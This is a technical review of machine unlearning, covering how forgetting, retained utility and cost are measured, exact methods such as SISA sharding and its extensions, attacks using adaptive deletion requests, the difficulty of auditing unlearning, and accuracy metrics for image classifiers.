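# Machine unlearning benchmarks: how forgetting and retained utility are measured, and what the measurements leave out

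## What machine unlearning is and what a test compares

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model. The straightforward way is to train a new model without those data. For large models this takes so much time and computing power that researchers look for shortcuts, most of which adjust the existing model. An unlearning benchmark is a standard test for such shortcuts. It fixes a model, some data to forget and a set of measurements, so that researchers can compare different methods on the same terms. Choosing the measurements is the hard part, because nobody can look inside a large model and check whether a given record is still there.

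### Why deleting the record is not enough

Deleting a row from a database deletes the record it holds, but a neural network doesn't store its training examples separately. It consists of numbers called weights, billions of them in a large language model, and training adjusts nearly all of them a little with every batch of examples. Each weight therefore carries traces of many examples, and deleting one from the training data afterwards doesn't change the weights. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) note in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that someone who can only send queries to the model can often still recover information about the deleted example. One method is membership inference, which is guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data.

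The term "machine unlearning" dates to 2015, when Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* illustrated the problem with an example from their own laboratory. A colleague lent his laptop to a friend, who searched Google for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". The colleague later deleted the search from his history, but his phone kept showing him news about the programme.

Their remedy works for models that rest on sums. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, can sort programs into harmless and malicious ones using only counts, such as the number of malicious programs in the training data that contain a certain feature. To forget one program, the operator subtracts one from every count that included it and recomputes the probabilities, which gives the same result as retraining without it. On a naive Bayes detector of malicious JavaScript, the subtraction took 987 milliseconds,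 while retraining took a day and two hours. The method doesn't work for deep networks, because each example shifts the weights and so changes what the network learns from the next one. After thousands of such steps, an example's contribution is no longer a separate term that the operator could subtract.

### Who asks for removal, and why

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from the law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since 2018 given people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions, and California's Consumer Privacy Act contains a similar right. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad observe in a 2026 law review article, *Forget Me Not?*, that legislators wrote such rules with databases in mind. Whether the rules apply to trained models is unsettled. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues report in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024)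 that machine learning researchers commonly read Article 17 as covering the model as well as the data, but that this reading is still very much open to debate. Deleting an entire model at one person's request would be extreme, since the model also rests on data from thousands of other people, so unlearning appeals to companies and regulators as a middle course.

Research teams face the same problem. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reprints an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers. In it, the Biobank told a research team that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted anyone to use their data. Researchers have trained thousands of classifiers on the Biobank's records.

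Copyright holders have sued OpenAI and Meta, among others, over the use of their works in training, and unlearning looks like a way to comply with takedown requests. Operators may also want to remove the effect of faulty data. Cao and Yang considered attackers who plant misleading examples in the training data of a spam filter or malware detector. Once the planted examples are found, the operator has to remove their effect before anyone can rely on the model again.

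A newer motive for unlearning is to remove hazardous knowledge. Developers and governments worry that a language model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Requests to remove this knowledge usually don't include a list of records to delete. A model can assemble dangerous chemistry from individually harmless material. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high school chemistry curriculum already contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules.

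### The models in the comparison

When there is a list of records to forget, the problem can be stated precisely. Let $D$ be the training data. The forget set $D_f$ is the part of $D$ whose influence should be removed, and the retain set $D_r$ is the rest, whose influence should stay. Running a training algorithm $A$ on all of $D$ produces the original model, $A(D)$. An unlearning algorithm $U$ takes the original model and the data and returns the unlearned model. The standard of comparison is the retrained model, $A(D_r)$, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, so the forget set cannot have influenced it.

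A good unlearned model has to perform on the forget set as a model that never trained on it would, and that retrained model may still do well. If the forget set is one photograph of a cat, for example, a retrained classifier will still recognise cats, quite possibly including the one in the photograph.

Retraining on the same data with different random seeds produces different models, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Suppose an unlearned classifier gives the correct label of a forgotten photograph a probability of 0.71, and a retrained one gives it 0.64. The gap may come from the photograph's leftover influence or from the choice of seed, and the only way to tell is to measure how much retrained models differ from one another.

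Cao and Yang had already noticed that retraining can produce different systems. They counted unlearning as complete if the resulting system agreed with any one of them. Ginart and colleagues required the unlearning procedure to produce the same models as retraining, with the same probabilities. An algorithm that always returned the same model, chosen from those retraining could have produced, would pass Cao and Yang's test but fail Ginart's.

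### Exact and approximate unlearning

Write $P_u(T)$ for the probability that the unlearned model belongs to some set $T$ of possible models, and $P_r(T)$ for the probability that a retrained model does. Unlearning is exact if, for every $T$,

$$P_u(T) = P_r(T).$$

Any property of a model, such as having a weight in a certain range or giving a certain answer to a certain question, is exactly as common among unlearned models as among retrained ones. An observer given one model can therefore do no better than guess which procedure produced it.

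Ginart and colleagues achieved this for k-means clustering, which groups data points around centres. One of their two algorithms rounds the centres to a grid, so that deleting a single point rarely moves any of them and the operator seldom has to recompute the clustering. Their algorithms made deletion over a hundred times faster on average across six datasets. For deep networks, the only known exact approach is to retrain all or part of the model, according to Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*. SISA keeps the retrained part small by training separate models on separate parts of the data.

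Approximate unlearning relaxes the equality. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, give the general form: choose a measure of distance between the two distributions and a tolerance $\tau$, and require

$$\mathrm{Dist}(P_u, P_r) \le \tau.$$

The distance may concern the weights themselves or only the model's behaviour. The most common version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person's data. An algorithm achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every $T$,

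$$P_u(T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P_r(T) + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad P_r(T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P_u(T) + \delta.$$

*Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes $\varepsilon$ as a multiplicative margin of error and $\delta$ as an additive one. When both are zero, the definition reduces to exact unlearning. If 10% of retrained models have a certain property, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the share of unlearned models with that property must lie between about 8% and 12%. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 3 with the same $\delta$ leaves the share almost unconstrained, since it may lie anywhere between about 0.5% and 96%.

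The definition also has a reading as a guessing game, and this is what makes it measurable. An attacker receives a model and must say whether it is unlearned or retrained. The attacker can err in two ways, with a false positive rate (FPR) and a false negative rate (FNR), and Triantafillou and colleagues adapt a result from differential privacy that ties the two together:

$$\mathrm{FPR} + e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FNR} \ge 1 - \delta,$$

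and likewise with the two rates swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, no attacker can keep both rates low, however much computing power they have. A tester can run this backwards. An attacker who errs only 5% of the time in each direction shows that, at $\delta = 0$, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9. The figure is a floor, and a cleverer attacker might raise it.

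Some methods come with a proof that they stay within a stated $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) introduced such certificates and derived one for linear classifiers. Most later proofs also need a convex loss, roughly a training problem with a single valley. Deep networks do not have one, and only a handful of certified methods cover them. The remaining methods for deep networks are heuristics that look reasonable but have no proven guarantee.

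Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested how much the missing proof matters in practice, using an image dataset (CIFAR-100) and Shakespeare's text. In each of many runs, they trained a model with a random half of some candidate batches, unlearned that half, and then guessed from the unlearned model which batches had been in the training data. The certified methods gave very small lower bounds on $\varepsilon$, while the heuristic ones often gave bounds above 50 to 60. Since $e^{50}$ is about 5 followed by 21 zeros, an $\varepsilon$ that large guarantees practically nothing. The auditors had advantages that an ordinary attacker would lack, including knowledge of the starting weights and the order of the data, but they had the same advantages when testing the certified methods. A small bound is weaker evidence than a large one, because it only means that this particular attack failed.

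A formal certificate of unlearning usually covers every possible forget set. The version that Triantafillou and colleagues use fixes one dataset and one forget set, so a good $\varepsilon$ there may not carry over to other deletions. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) questions whether "trained without the data point" is a well-defined condition at all. Different batches of data can produce practically the same training step, so runs with and without a given record can arrive at practically the same weights, and inspecting those weights cannot show whether the record was used.

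### Forgetting, utility and cost

Benchmarks need more than a closeness score. They measure how well a method forgets, how much of its general ability the model keeps (its utility), and how much computation the method takes. A method can do well on two of these and badly on the third. Returning the original model unchanged takes no computation and preserves every ability, but it forgets nothing. Wiping the weights also takes almost no computation, but it removes everything the model learned along with the forget set. Retraining without the forget set achieves both forgetting and utility, but it requires a full training run.

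The first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, shows one way to combine these. In 2023, 1,121 teams received a model that estimates age from photographs of faces and had to remove the influence of some of the people in its training data. Triantafillou and colleagues, who organised the competition, computed a forgetting score from estimates of $\varepsilon$ for each example in the forget set. They multiplied this score by the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained model's accuracy on the retain set, and by the same ratio on a separate test set. A method that kept 95% of the retrained model's accuracy on the retain set and 90% on the test set would thus lose about 14% of its forgetting score. Methods could take no more than roughly a fifth of the time that retraining would take.

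The formal definition of unlearning does not require multiplying the forgetting score by utility. It counts lost accuracy as one more difference from the retrained model. Organisers who give utility its own factor are deciding how much loss of utility to accept for a given amount of forgetting.

### The approximate methods

A few heuristic methods appear in nearly every comparison of unlearning for language models. One is gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the forget set. The loss measures how badly the model predicts its examples, and ordinary training lowers it. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe gradient ascent as notoriously unstable at scale and prone to damaging unrelated abilities.

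Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also reduces the probability of the forget-set answers, but it compares that probability with the original model's and reduces it more weakly once it has fallen far enough. This slows the collapse that gradient ascent tends to cause. SimNPO is a simpler variant that adjusts for answer length instead of comparing with the original model. Alternate preference optimisation (AltPO) lowers the probability of the true answer while raising that of plausible invented ones, so that the model still gives coherent answers.

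RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains a model to change its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading a text. The training pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random direction and keeps those for harmless text near their original values. Prompt-based methods don't change the model's weights. The operator puts an instruction before the user's question, telling the model to answer as if it did not know the subject.

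### Whether this is unlearning at all

Yoon and colleagues think most of these methods should be called something else. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for work that specifies a forget set and aims to match a model retrained without it. They class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, which means making a model stop producing some content whether or not the influence of the training data is gone. They class methods that scramble internal activations, such as RMU, as obfuscation. In their scheme, overwriting a fact with a substitute is editing, and training a model to reply "I don't know" is refusal.

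Part of their argument is that requests to forget a topic have no natural boundary. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. That is a policy decision, which the training data cannot settle. Their stronger argument is that a model can learn more than the examples themselves. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use, and the model becomes better at mathematics generally. Later the company must make the model unlearn the solutions. If the model then refuses to answer those particular problems, it appears to have forgotten them, but it keeps the general skill. A model retrained without the solutions would lack that skill, unless it also learned it from the remaining data.

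Yoon and colleagues fairly present the practical case for using the word "unlearning" more broadly. In many deployments the danger is exposure, so a system that reliably withholds private data or weapons instructions does what its operator needs. Methods that withhold information often work without access to the training data, while retraining a frontier model just to obtain a reference is often infeasible. The retrained model also may not behave as people want. It may invent an answer where it lacks the facts, or give the supposedly forgotten answer because the same information appears elsewhere in the data. Yoon and colleagues accept these points but reply that an easier goal is still a different goal. That seems right as far as evidence is concerned, because a model's refusal to answer a fixed list of questions is weak evidence of what its weights contain.

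Bogen and colleagues draw a similar distinction from a law and policy perspective, though they use "unlearning" for both removing data and suppressing outputs. They argue that achieving one goal does not achieve the other. A model retrained without a certain phone number might still produce it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, can draw something very like Mickey Mouse, having learned the character from people's holiday photographs. Conversely, a filter that blocks images of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the system still contains the information even if the image model does not.

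Which goal matters depends on who is asking. A person who never consented to the use of their data may want it removed from training and not care what the model can infer afterwards. By contrast, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that Google had to keep certain links out of search results in the relevant countries, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues suspect that the interested parties often care mainly about suppression.

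The word "unlearning" is probably the least important part of the dispute. Yoon and colleagues would accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each had its own standard of evidence. Existing benchmarks already differ in this way. TOFU, which tests language models on facts about invented authors, has a forget set and a retrained model to compare against. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, has neither, so a low score on it is evidence of suppression but doesn't show whether any influence of the training data has been removed.

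## Exact unlearning by training on separate shards

Since exact unlearning in a deep network requires retraining, the way to reduce the computation is to organise the original training so that each deletion affects only a small part of the model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed such a method in *Machine Unlearning*, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. Most later exact methods for neural networks build on it.

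### How SISA trains and deletes

In SISA, the operator first divides the training data at random into $S$ shards, with each example in exactly one, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing, so an example can influence only the model for its own shard. Ordinary distributed training also splits data among machines, but the machines share their weight updates, so every example influences the whole model.

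The operator then divides each shard into $R$ slices. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on until it trains on the whole shard. After each stage, the operator saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. With 20 shards of 50 slices, this produces 1,000 checkpoints. Bourtoule and colleagues considered the storage worth paying for, because a gigabyte in the cloud then cost between 2 and 6 cents a month, while the cheapest GPUs cost at least 25 cents an hour.

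Each model votes on the label for a new image, and the majority wins. The operator can instead average the models' probabilities, which also takes account of the labels each model rated less likely. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training a further model to weight the votes, but it improved accuracy only modestly and would need retraining whenever someone deleted an example in its training data.

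Suppose a person asks the operator to delete a photograph in slice 30 of shard 7. The operator deletes it, loads the checkpoint of shard 7's model from after slice 29, and repeats training stages 30 to 50 without the photograph. The other 19 models were not trained on the photograph, so they stay unchanged. If the photograph had been in the first slice, the operator would have had to retrain shard 7's model from random weights.

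The resulting ensemble has the same distribution as one that SISA would have produced from the retain set alone. This makes the unlearning exact, but the comparison is with a retrained sharded ensemble. Both ensembles are often less accurate than a single model trained on the whole retain set, and the guarantee doesn't rule this out.

### The cost of one request

Bourtoule and colleagues measure how much work unlearning takes by counting the training examples the operator has to process again, because running times vary with hardware and software. They checked on three datasets that training time grows in proportion to this number.

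If $N$ examples are spread evenly over $S$ shards, a request to delete one example affects only a model trained on $N/S$ examples. Retraining that model takes $1/S$ of the compute needed for full retraining.

The saving from slicing is harder to work out, because later stages train on more data than earlier ones. Let $n = N/S$ be the size of a shard, and suppose that ordinary training would make $E$ passes over it. Stage $i$ covers $i$ slices, or $in/R$ examples. To keep the total amount of training the same, each stage makes $2E/(R+1)$ passes over its data. A request in slice $r$ forces the operator to repeat stages $r$ to $R$, which costs

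$$C(r) = \sum_{i=r}^{R} \frac{2E}{R+1}\cdot\frac{in}{R} = En\left(1 - \frac{r(r-1)}{R(R+1)}\right).$$

Here $En$ is the cost of training on the whole shard. If the request falls in the last slice, only the final stage has to be repeated and the speed-up is $(R+1)/2$. If it falls in the first slice, slicing saves nothing. When all slices are equally likely, the average cost is

$$En\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}\right),$$

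so the speed-up approaches 1.5 as the number of slices grows and never exceeds it. The late stages are the expensive ones, and most requests force the operator to repeat them. Even a request in slice 25 of 50 costs 76% of the shard's training.

Multiplying the two best cases gives a speed-up of $S(R+1)/2$, which is 510 for 20 shards of 50 slices. This applies to a single request that falls in the last slice, which happens 1 time in 50. On average, handling a single request is about 30 times faster than full retraining.

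### Several requests at once

Bourtoule and colleagues reported much smaller speed-ups in 2019 because they batched several deletion requests before retraining. Full retraining handles the whole batch in one run, whereas SISA has to retrain every shard that contains a deleted example.

With 8 random requests and 20 shards, the probability that a given shard receives no requests is $(19/20)^8$, or about 0.66. On average, the requests affect 6.7 shards, about a third of the total, so sharding alone gives a speed-up of about 3. Slicing multiplies this by roughly 1.5, to about 4.4. The exact average is nearer 4.2, because a shard with two requests has to restart from the earlier one. Bourtoule and colleagues reported a speed-up of 4.63 for 8 requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records.

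The same calculation comes close to their other results. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, ImageNet contains 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and Mini-ImageNet is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Requests | Shards hit on average | Calculated speed-up | Reported speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 4 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 8.01 | 16.7 points |
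| Purchase | 8 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 4.63 | under 2 points |
| SVHN | 18 | 12.1 | 2.2 | 2.45 | under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 1.36 | 19.45 points (top-5) |

Each test deleted about 0.003% of the dataset, so larger datasets had more deletion requests spread across the same 20 shards. The figure for ImageNet is low mainly because the requests hit nearly every shard, and the difficulty of the task contributed little.

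Bourtoule and colleagues calculated that SISA stops saving time once a batch contains more than about three deletion requests per shard. They expected real batches to stay well below this, citing a rate of around one request per million records from Google research. An operator who knows which people are most likely to request deletion can also group their data in a few shards.

### The loss of accuracy

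A model trained on one twentieth of the data may learn its task badly, which Bourtoule and colleagues call the problem of weak learners. The number of examples per class matters most. With 20 shards, each model trained on the two-class Purchase dataset still gets about 6,000 examples per class, while each ImageNet model gets about 64 images per class, and fewer for classes that were already rare.

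Voting makes up for part of the loss, but probably less than in most ensembles, because all the SISA models have the same architecture and training settings. A single ImageNet model has the right label among its first five guesses (top-5 accuracy) 92.87% of the time. SISA's accuracy was 16.14 points lower on average with plain voting, and 11.77 points lower when the models' probabilities were averaged. With more than 20 shards, accuracy fell by over 5 points even on the easy datasets.

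Bourtoule and colleagues also tested the cruder method of training on one shard and ignoring the rest. Deletion then requires only $1/S$ as much retraining as in SISA, because most requests concern data the model never used. But the model is less accurate than the SISA ensemble, so a fast deletion time is of little use for judging a method unless its accuracy is also reported.

Transfer learning helps with weak learners. The operator starts from a model already trained on public data and fine-tunes a copy on each shard. Bourtoule and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. With 10 shards, top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, fell by about 4 points and top-5 accuracy by less than 1. The paper's introduction gives the loss as about 2 points. The 19.45-point loss on ImageNet comes from a different task, so comparing the two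 figures doesn't show how much transfer learning reduces the loss.

Transfer learning also limits SISA's guarantee to the fine-tuning data, because SISA cannot remove what the starting model learned from public data. The extensions of SISA to large pre-trained models have the same limit.

### Extensions to larger models

Fine-tuning makes it practical to use many more shards. *SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues) leaves a large pre-trained image model unchanged and trains only a small add-on module, called an adapter, for each shard. A single GPU can train hundreds of adapters in under ten minutes. Each adapter also trains on some of the other shards, which gives it more data to learn from, but deleting an example then requires retraining every adapter that used its shard. If each adapter trained on $d$ other shards chosen at random, the amount of retraining would grow with $d^2$. To make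 it grow only with $d$, *SAFE* divides the shards into groups of size $d$ and trains each adapter only on shards from its own group.

With 256 shards, SAFE averaged 77.6% accuracy over seven image datasets. SISA with the same adapters averaged 63.3%, and a model without shards averaged 85.0%. Much of the improvement over SISA came from a second component, a simple classifier that compares an image with the average of each class. Adding this classifier to SISA, without any borrowing between shards, raised accuracy to 73.8%. The classifier unlearns an example by subtracting it from the class average, much as Cao and Yang subtracted from counts.

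The average also hides large differences between datasets. SAFE scored 87.8% on pictures of dog breeds, almost the same as without shards, but on car models its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 36.2%. Dukler and colleagues suggest that sharding does less harm when the pictures resemble those used in pre-training, because the pre-trained model already contains much of the useful information. If so, exact unlearning reduces accuracy least when the deletable data contributed least to the model's performance.

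*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) addresses another drawback of SISA, that part of the system is out of service while it retrains. Its method, S³T, first trains an adapter in the network's top layer on the first slice of data. It then freezes that adapter and trains one in the layer below on the first two slices together, and so on downwards. An example in slice 3 can therefore influence only the third adapter and those after it. The operator can delete the example immediately by switching these adapters off, but the model also loses what they learned from other examples.

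Deleting an example from the slice trained first would switch off every adapter, so S³T trains several copies with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders could be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. If someone deletes an example from slice 1, the last copy still has three working adapters.

In a test with 5 shards, 32 slices and 8 orders, S³T handled 1.6 times as many deletion requests as SISA before it needed retraining from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S³T to handle 1,000 requests. Training in layers had little effect on a language model with 13 billion parameters, which scored 51.6% on a test of general knowledge, against 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. S³T requires extra training before deployment, and its accuracy declines as requests come in.

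S³T removes all influence of the deleted example, but it doesn't strictly meet the definition of exact unlearning. It leaves some adapters switched off, while a model retrained on the retain set would have them all switched on, so the distributions of the two models differ. A benchmark that measured distance from the retrained model would find a gap even though no influence of the forget set remained.

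Language models can also learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Deleting an example then only requires choosing another one. In *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024) choose the examples by grouping the training data into clusters and taking the example nearest the centre of each. They use Ginart and colleagues' rounded version of k-means, so a deletion rarely changes the clusters. On 15 tasks, they compared this method with fine-tuning LLaMA on one, two or four shards. The method was about as accurate as fine-tuning on several tasks, but the results varied a lot between tasks.

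Deletion costs almost nothing with this method, but the longer prompt makes every query more expensive. Muresanu and colleagues therefore calculate how many queries per deletion request a method can handle before ordinary fine-tuning, with full retraining after each request, becomes cheaper:

$$\text{break-even} = \frac{U_{\text{ordinary}} - U_{\text{method}}}{I_{\text{method}} - I_{\text{ordinary}}},$$

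where $U$ is the cost of a deletion and $I$ the cost of a query. On a task about sports, a deletion by retraining took 71 trillion arithmetic operations. A query took 7.0 billion with the fine-tuned model and 20.7 billion with two examples in the prompt. The break-even point is about 5,200 queries per deletion. For fine-tuning on four shards it is about 2,700, because every query has to run four models. A busy service with few deletion requests could easily exceed these numbers, and would then do better to retrain. With more fine-tuning data, retraining would cost more and the break-even point would be higher.

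Ordinary SISA is poorly suited to removing a whole class, because every slice contains some examples of that class. Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*, assign different classes to different slices instead. Because a model trained this way tends to get worse at recognizing the early classes as it learns the later ones, they mix 30% of the earlier examples into each later stage. They also add a gating network that selects which shard's model classifies an image. On CIFAR-10, with two shards of three slices, retraining took 17.3 seconds on average, compared with 69.9 seconds for a single model. Accuracy before any deletion was 73.1%, compared with 81.7% for the single model.

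Mahi and colleagues describe the unlearning as exact. As evidence, they report that the model no longer labels any picture "dog" after the dog class is deleted, but a model that merely suppressed the label would pass the same check. The system as a whole is also not exact, because the gating network learned from the dog pictures and the operator doesn't retrain it after the deletion. Mahi and colleagues reply that the network stores only which shard each class belongs to. But it learned this by training on the pictures, so its weights can still carry their influence.

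### Requests that depend on the model

The proof that SISA is exact assumes that people choose what to delete without regard to the published models. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that the guarantee can fail when deletion requests depend on those models. People may want their data deleted because of what a model reveals. For example, security researchers might publish an attack that identifies some of the people in the training data, who then ask for deletion.

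Gupta and colleagues give a simple counterexample. A dataset contains two copies of every example, and the operator divides it at random into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that gives the right label for examples in its shard and a blank for all others. If the two copies of an example are in different shards, two of the three models give the right label, so the ensemble's majority vote is correct. This happens for about two thirds of the examples.

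Now someone requests deletion of every example that the ensemble gets right. Both copies of each remaining example are in the same shard, so the ensemble gets all of them wrong. If the operator ran SISA afresh on the remaining data, it would divide the examples among the shards at random again, and the new ensemble would get about two thirds of them right. Anyone could tell the two ensembles apart by their accuracy, so SISA fails even a very loose version of the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition here.

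SISA fails when deletion requests depend on the model's answers, because it divides the data only once. Such requests also depend on that division, so the remaining data are no longer divided at random.

Gupta and colleagues also attacked neural networks trained with SISA on three small image datasets, with all the shards' models public. Networks tend to be overconfident about examples they trained on, so the attackers guessed that each example belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of its label. They then deleted the examples assigned to half of the shards. After full retraining, the models for those shards would have lower average accuracy than the other models half the time. After unlearning with SISA, the frequency differed from one half on all three datasets.

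The operator has retrained every model that used the deleted examples, so they do not survive in the weights. But the guarantee that nobody can distinguish unlearning from retraining does not hold. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) proves that even an algorithm that satisfies a stricter form of Gupta and colleagues' definition can expose a deleted record in later models. Its proposed safeguard is to ensure that requesters cannot identify the record from models released before the deletion.

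Gupta and colleagues propose hiding how the data are divided. The operator adds randomness to the voting, so that the published labels reveal little about the shards, and retrains everything after a fixed number of queries. They concede that their theorems give no useful guarantee in most realistic settings. In their experiments, a modest amount of noise during training defeated the attack and reduced accuracy only slightly, though a stronger attack might still succeed. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) say in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* that definitions that ignore such requests remain popular.

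### Whether an outsider can check

All of this assumes an honest operator, since a dishonest one could claim to have retrained the model without doing so. An auditor could demand a training log that lists the weights at every step and the batch of examples used to compute the next weights. The auditor then repeats the steps and accepts the log if the results match, with a small tolerance for differences between computers. If the deleted example appears in no batch, the operator seems to have retrained without it.

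*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* describes how an operator could forge such a log. A training step depends on the average gradient of the examples in its batch. In the log of the original training run, the operator replaces each batch that contains the deleted example with a batch from the remaining data that has nearly the same average gradient, and leaves the logged weights unchanged. The log passes the auditor's check, although the operator has retrained nothing and still has the original model.

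Thudi and colleagues conclude that even the full sequence of weights cannot prove that unlearning took place. An operator can at most prove to an auditor that it ran a particular algorithm. For this, Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which a program produces evidence that it ran correctly. The problem also affects SISA, for which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed that authorities could inspect an operator's code, because the code alone doesn't show which data the operator fed into it.

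Thudi and colleagues also consider approximate unlearning ill-defined. If training without an example could have produced the original model, then by a definition based on weights the model has already unlearned the example. This argument is convincing against definitions that look at a single model, but less so against definitions that compare probabilities, because a model that retraining could produce may still be very unlikely. They answer that an operator could choose batches so that the probabilities match too. But that would change the training algorithm, and the definition compares the unlearned model with the output of an algorithm fixed beforehand.

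Forgery is a minor concern for benchmarks, because the researchers run both the unlearning and the retraining themselves. It matters much more to a regulator, who sees only what the company provides. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also finds that definitions based on retraining are generally impossible to audit. It proposes testing whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the information to be removed, which requires no retrained model. It proves that this condition, together with a limit on lost utility, implies a form of approximate unlearning. Because the test uses only outputs, it cannot show what the weights still contain.

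### What to measure when forgetting is guaranteed

A proof of exactness applies to the algorithm, but the code may not implement that algorithm correctly. For example, it is easy to overlook a component that nobody retrains, like Mahi and colleagues' gating network. Tests for traces of the forget set are therefore still useful for finding mistakes, even though passing them adds nothing to a valid proof.

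Evaluations should compare an exact method's accuracy with that of a single model trained on the whole retain set. Comparing it with a freshly trained sharded ensemble would hide the loss from sharding, because sharding lowers the accuracy of both ensembles. Evaluations should also measure accuracy after many deletions, since SISA's shards shrink and S³T switches off more adapters as requests accumulate.

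Interpreting a speed-up requires knowing how many deletion requests the operator handled and whether it handled them in a batch. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the expected speed-up is about 30 for one request and 1.4 for 39. The total computation should also include any extra training before deployment and the work of answering queries, since an ensemble of 20 models does 20 times as much work per query as one model.

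Random deletions also leave part of the guarantee untested. A benchmark can include deletion requests chosen in response to the model's answers, as in Gupta and colleagues' attack. It can also let an attacker see the model before and after a deletion. Muresanu and colleagues warn that someone with both versions may be able to work out what was deleted, even when the unlearning was exact.

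## Accuracy and internal representations in image classifiers

Most approximate methods come without a proof, so researchers judge them by testing the unlearned model. They have done much of this testing on image classifiers, where each picture has one correct label and the networks are small enough to retrain for comparison.

### Accuracy and its targets

The basic measure is accuracy, the share of images that a model labels correctly. Forget accuracy is measured on the forget set, retain accuracy on the retain set, and test accuracy on images not used in training.

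The right target for forget accuracy depends on the forget set and is not always zero. In *MUBox*, a comparison of 23 unlearning methods, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and then retrained it without each of three forget sets in turn. The original model labelled every picture in all three sets correctly.

| Forget set | Retrained model's forget accuracy | Retrained model's test accuracy |
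|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random pictures from all ten classes | 90.1% | 92.9% |
| 1,000 of the 5,000 aeroplanes | 93.4% | 93.0% |
| All 5,000 aeroplanes | 0% | 84.2% |

A classifier can recognise an aeroplane in an image it was not trained on because it trained on thousands of other aeroplanes. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, accuracy on it after unlearning should therefore be close to test accuracy. The target is zero only when the forget set is an entire class, because a model retrained without that class never learns the label.

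If the retained data include other images of the same class, a method that reduces forget accuracy to zero has removed too much. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set. When Li and colleagues used it to forget 1,000 aeroplane images, forget accuracy fell to zero and retain accuracy fell to 91.3%, roughly what one would expect if the model had also stopped recognising the 4,000 aeroplane images it was supposed to keep.

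Test accuracy can also mislead when it includes the forgotten class. The retrained model in the last row scores 84.2% overall but about 93.5% on the nine classes other than aeroplanes, which make up a tenth of the test pictures. One method kept a test accuracy of 90.7% only because it still recognised 85% of the forgotten aeroplanes. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring test accuracy separately for forgotten and retained classes.

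The average gap puts these measurements into one number. With $f_u$ for the unlearned model and $f_r$ for the retrained one, it is

$$\text{average gap} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{D}\left|\mathrm{Acc}(f_u, D) - \mathrm{Acc}(f_r, D)\right|,$$

where $D$ runs over the forget, retain and test sets. There are several variants. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, divide each of the unlearned model's accuracies by the retrained model's, and add up how far the three ratios are from 1. They call the sum the retention deviation. Kim and colleagues subtract each gap from 1 and multiply the results, so that one large gap is enough to ruin the score.

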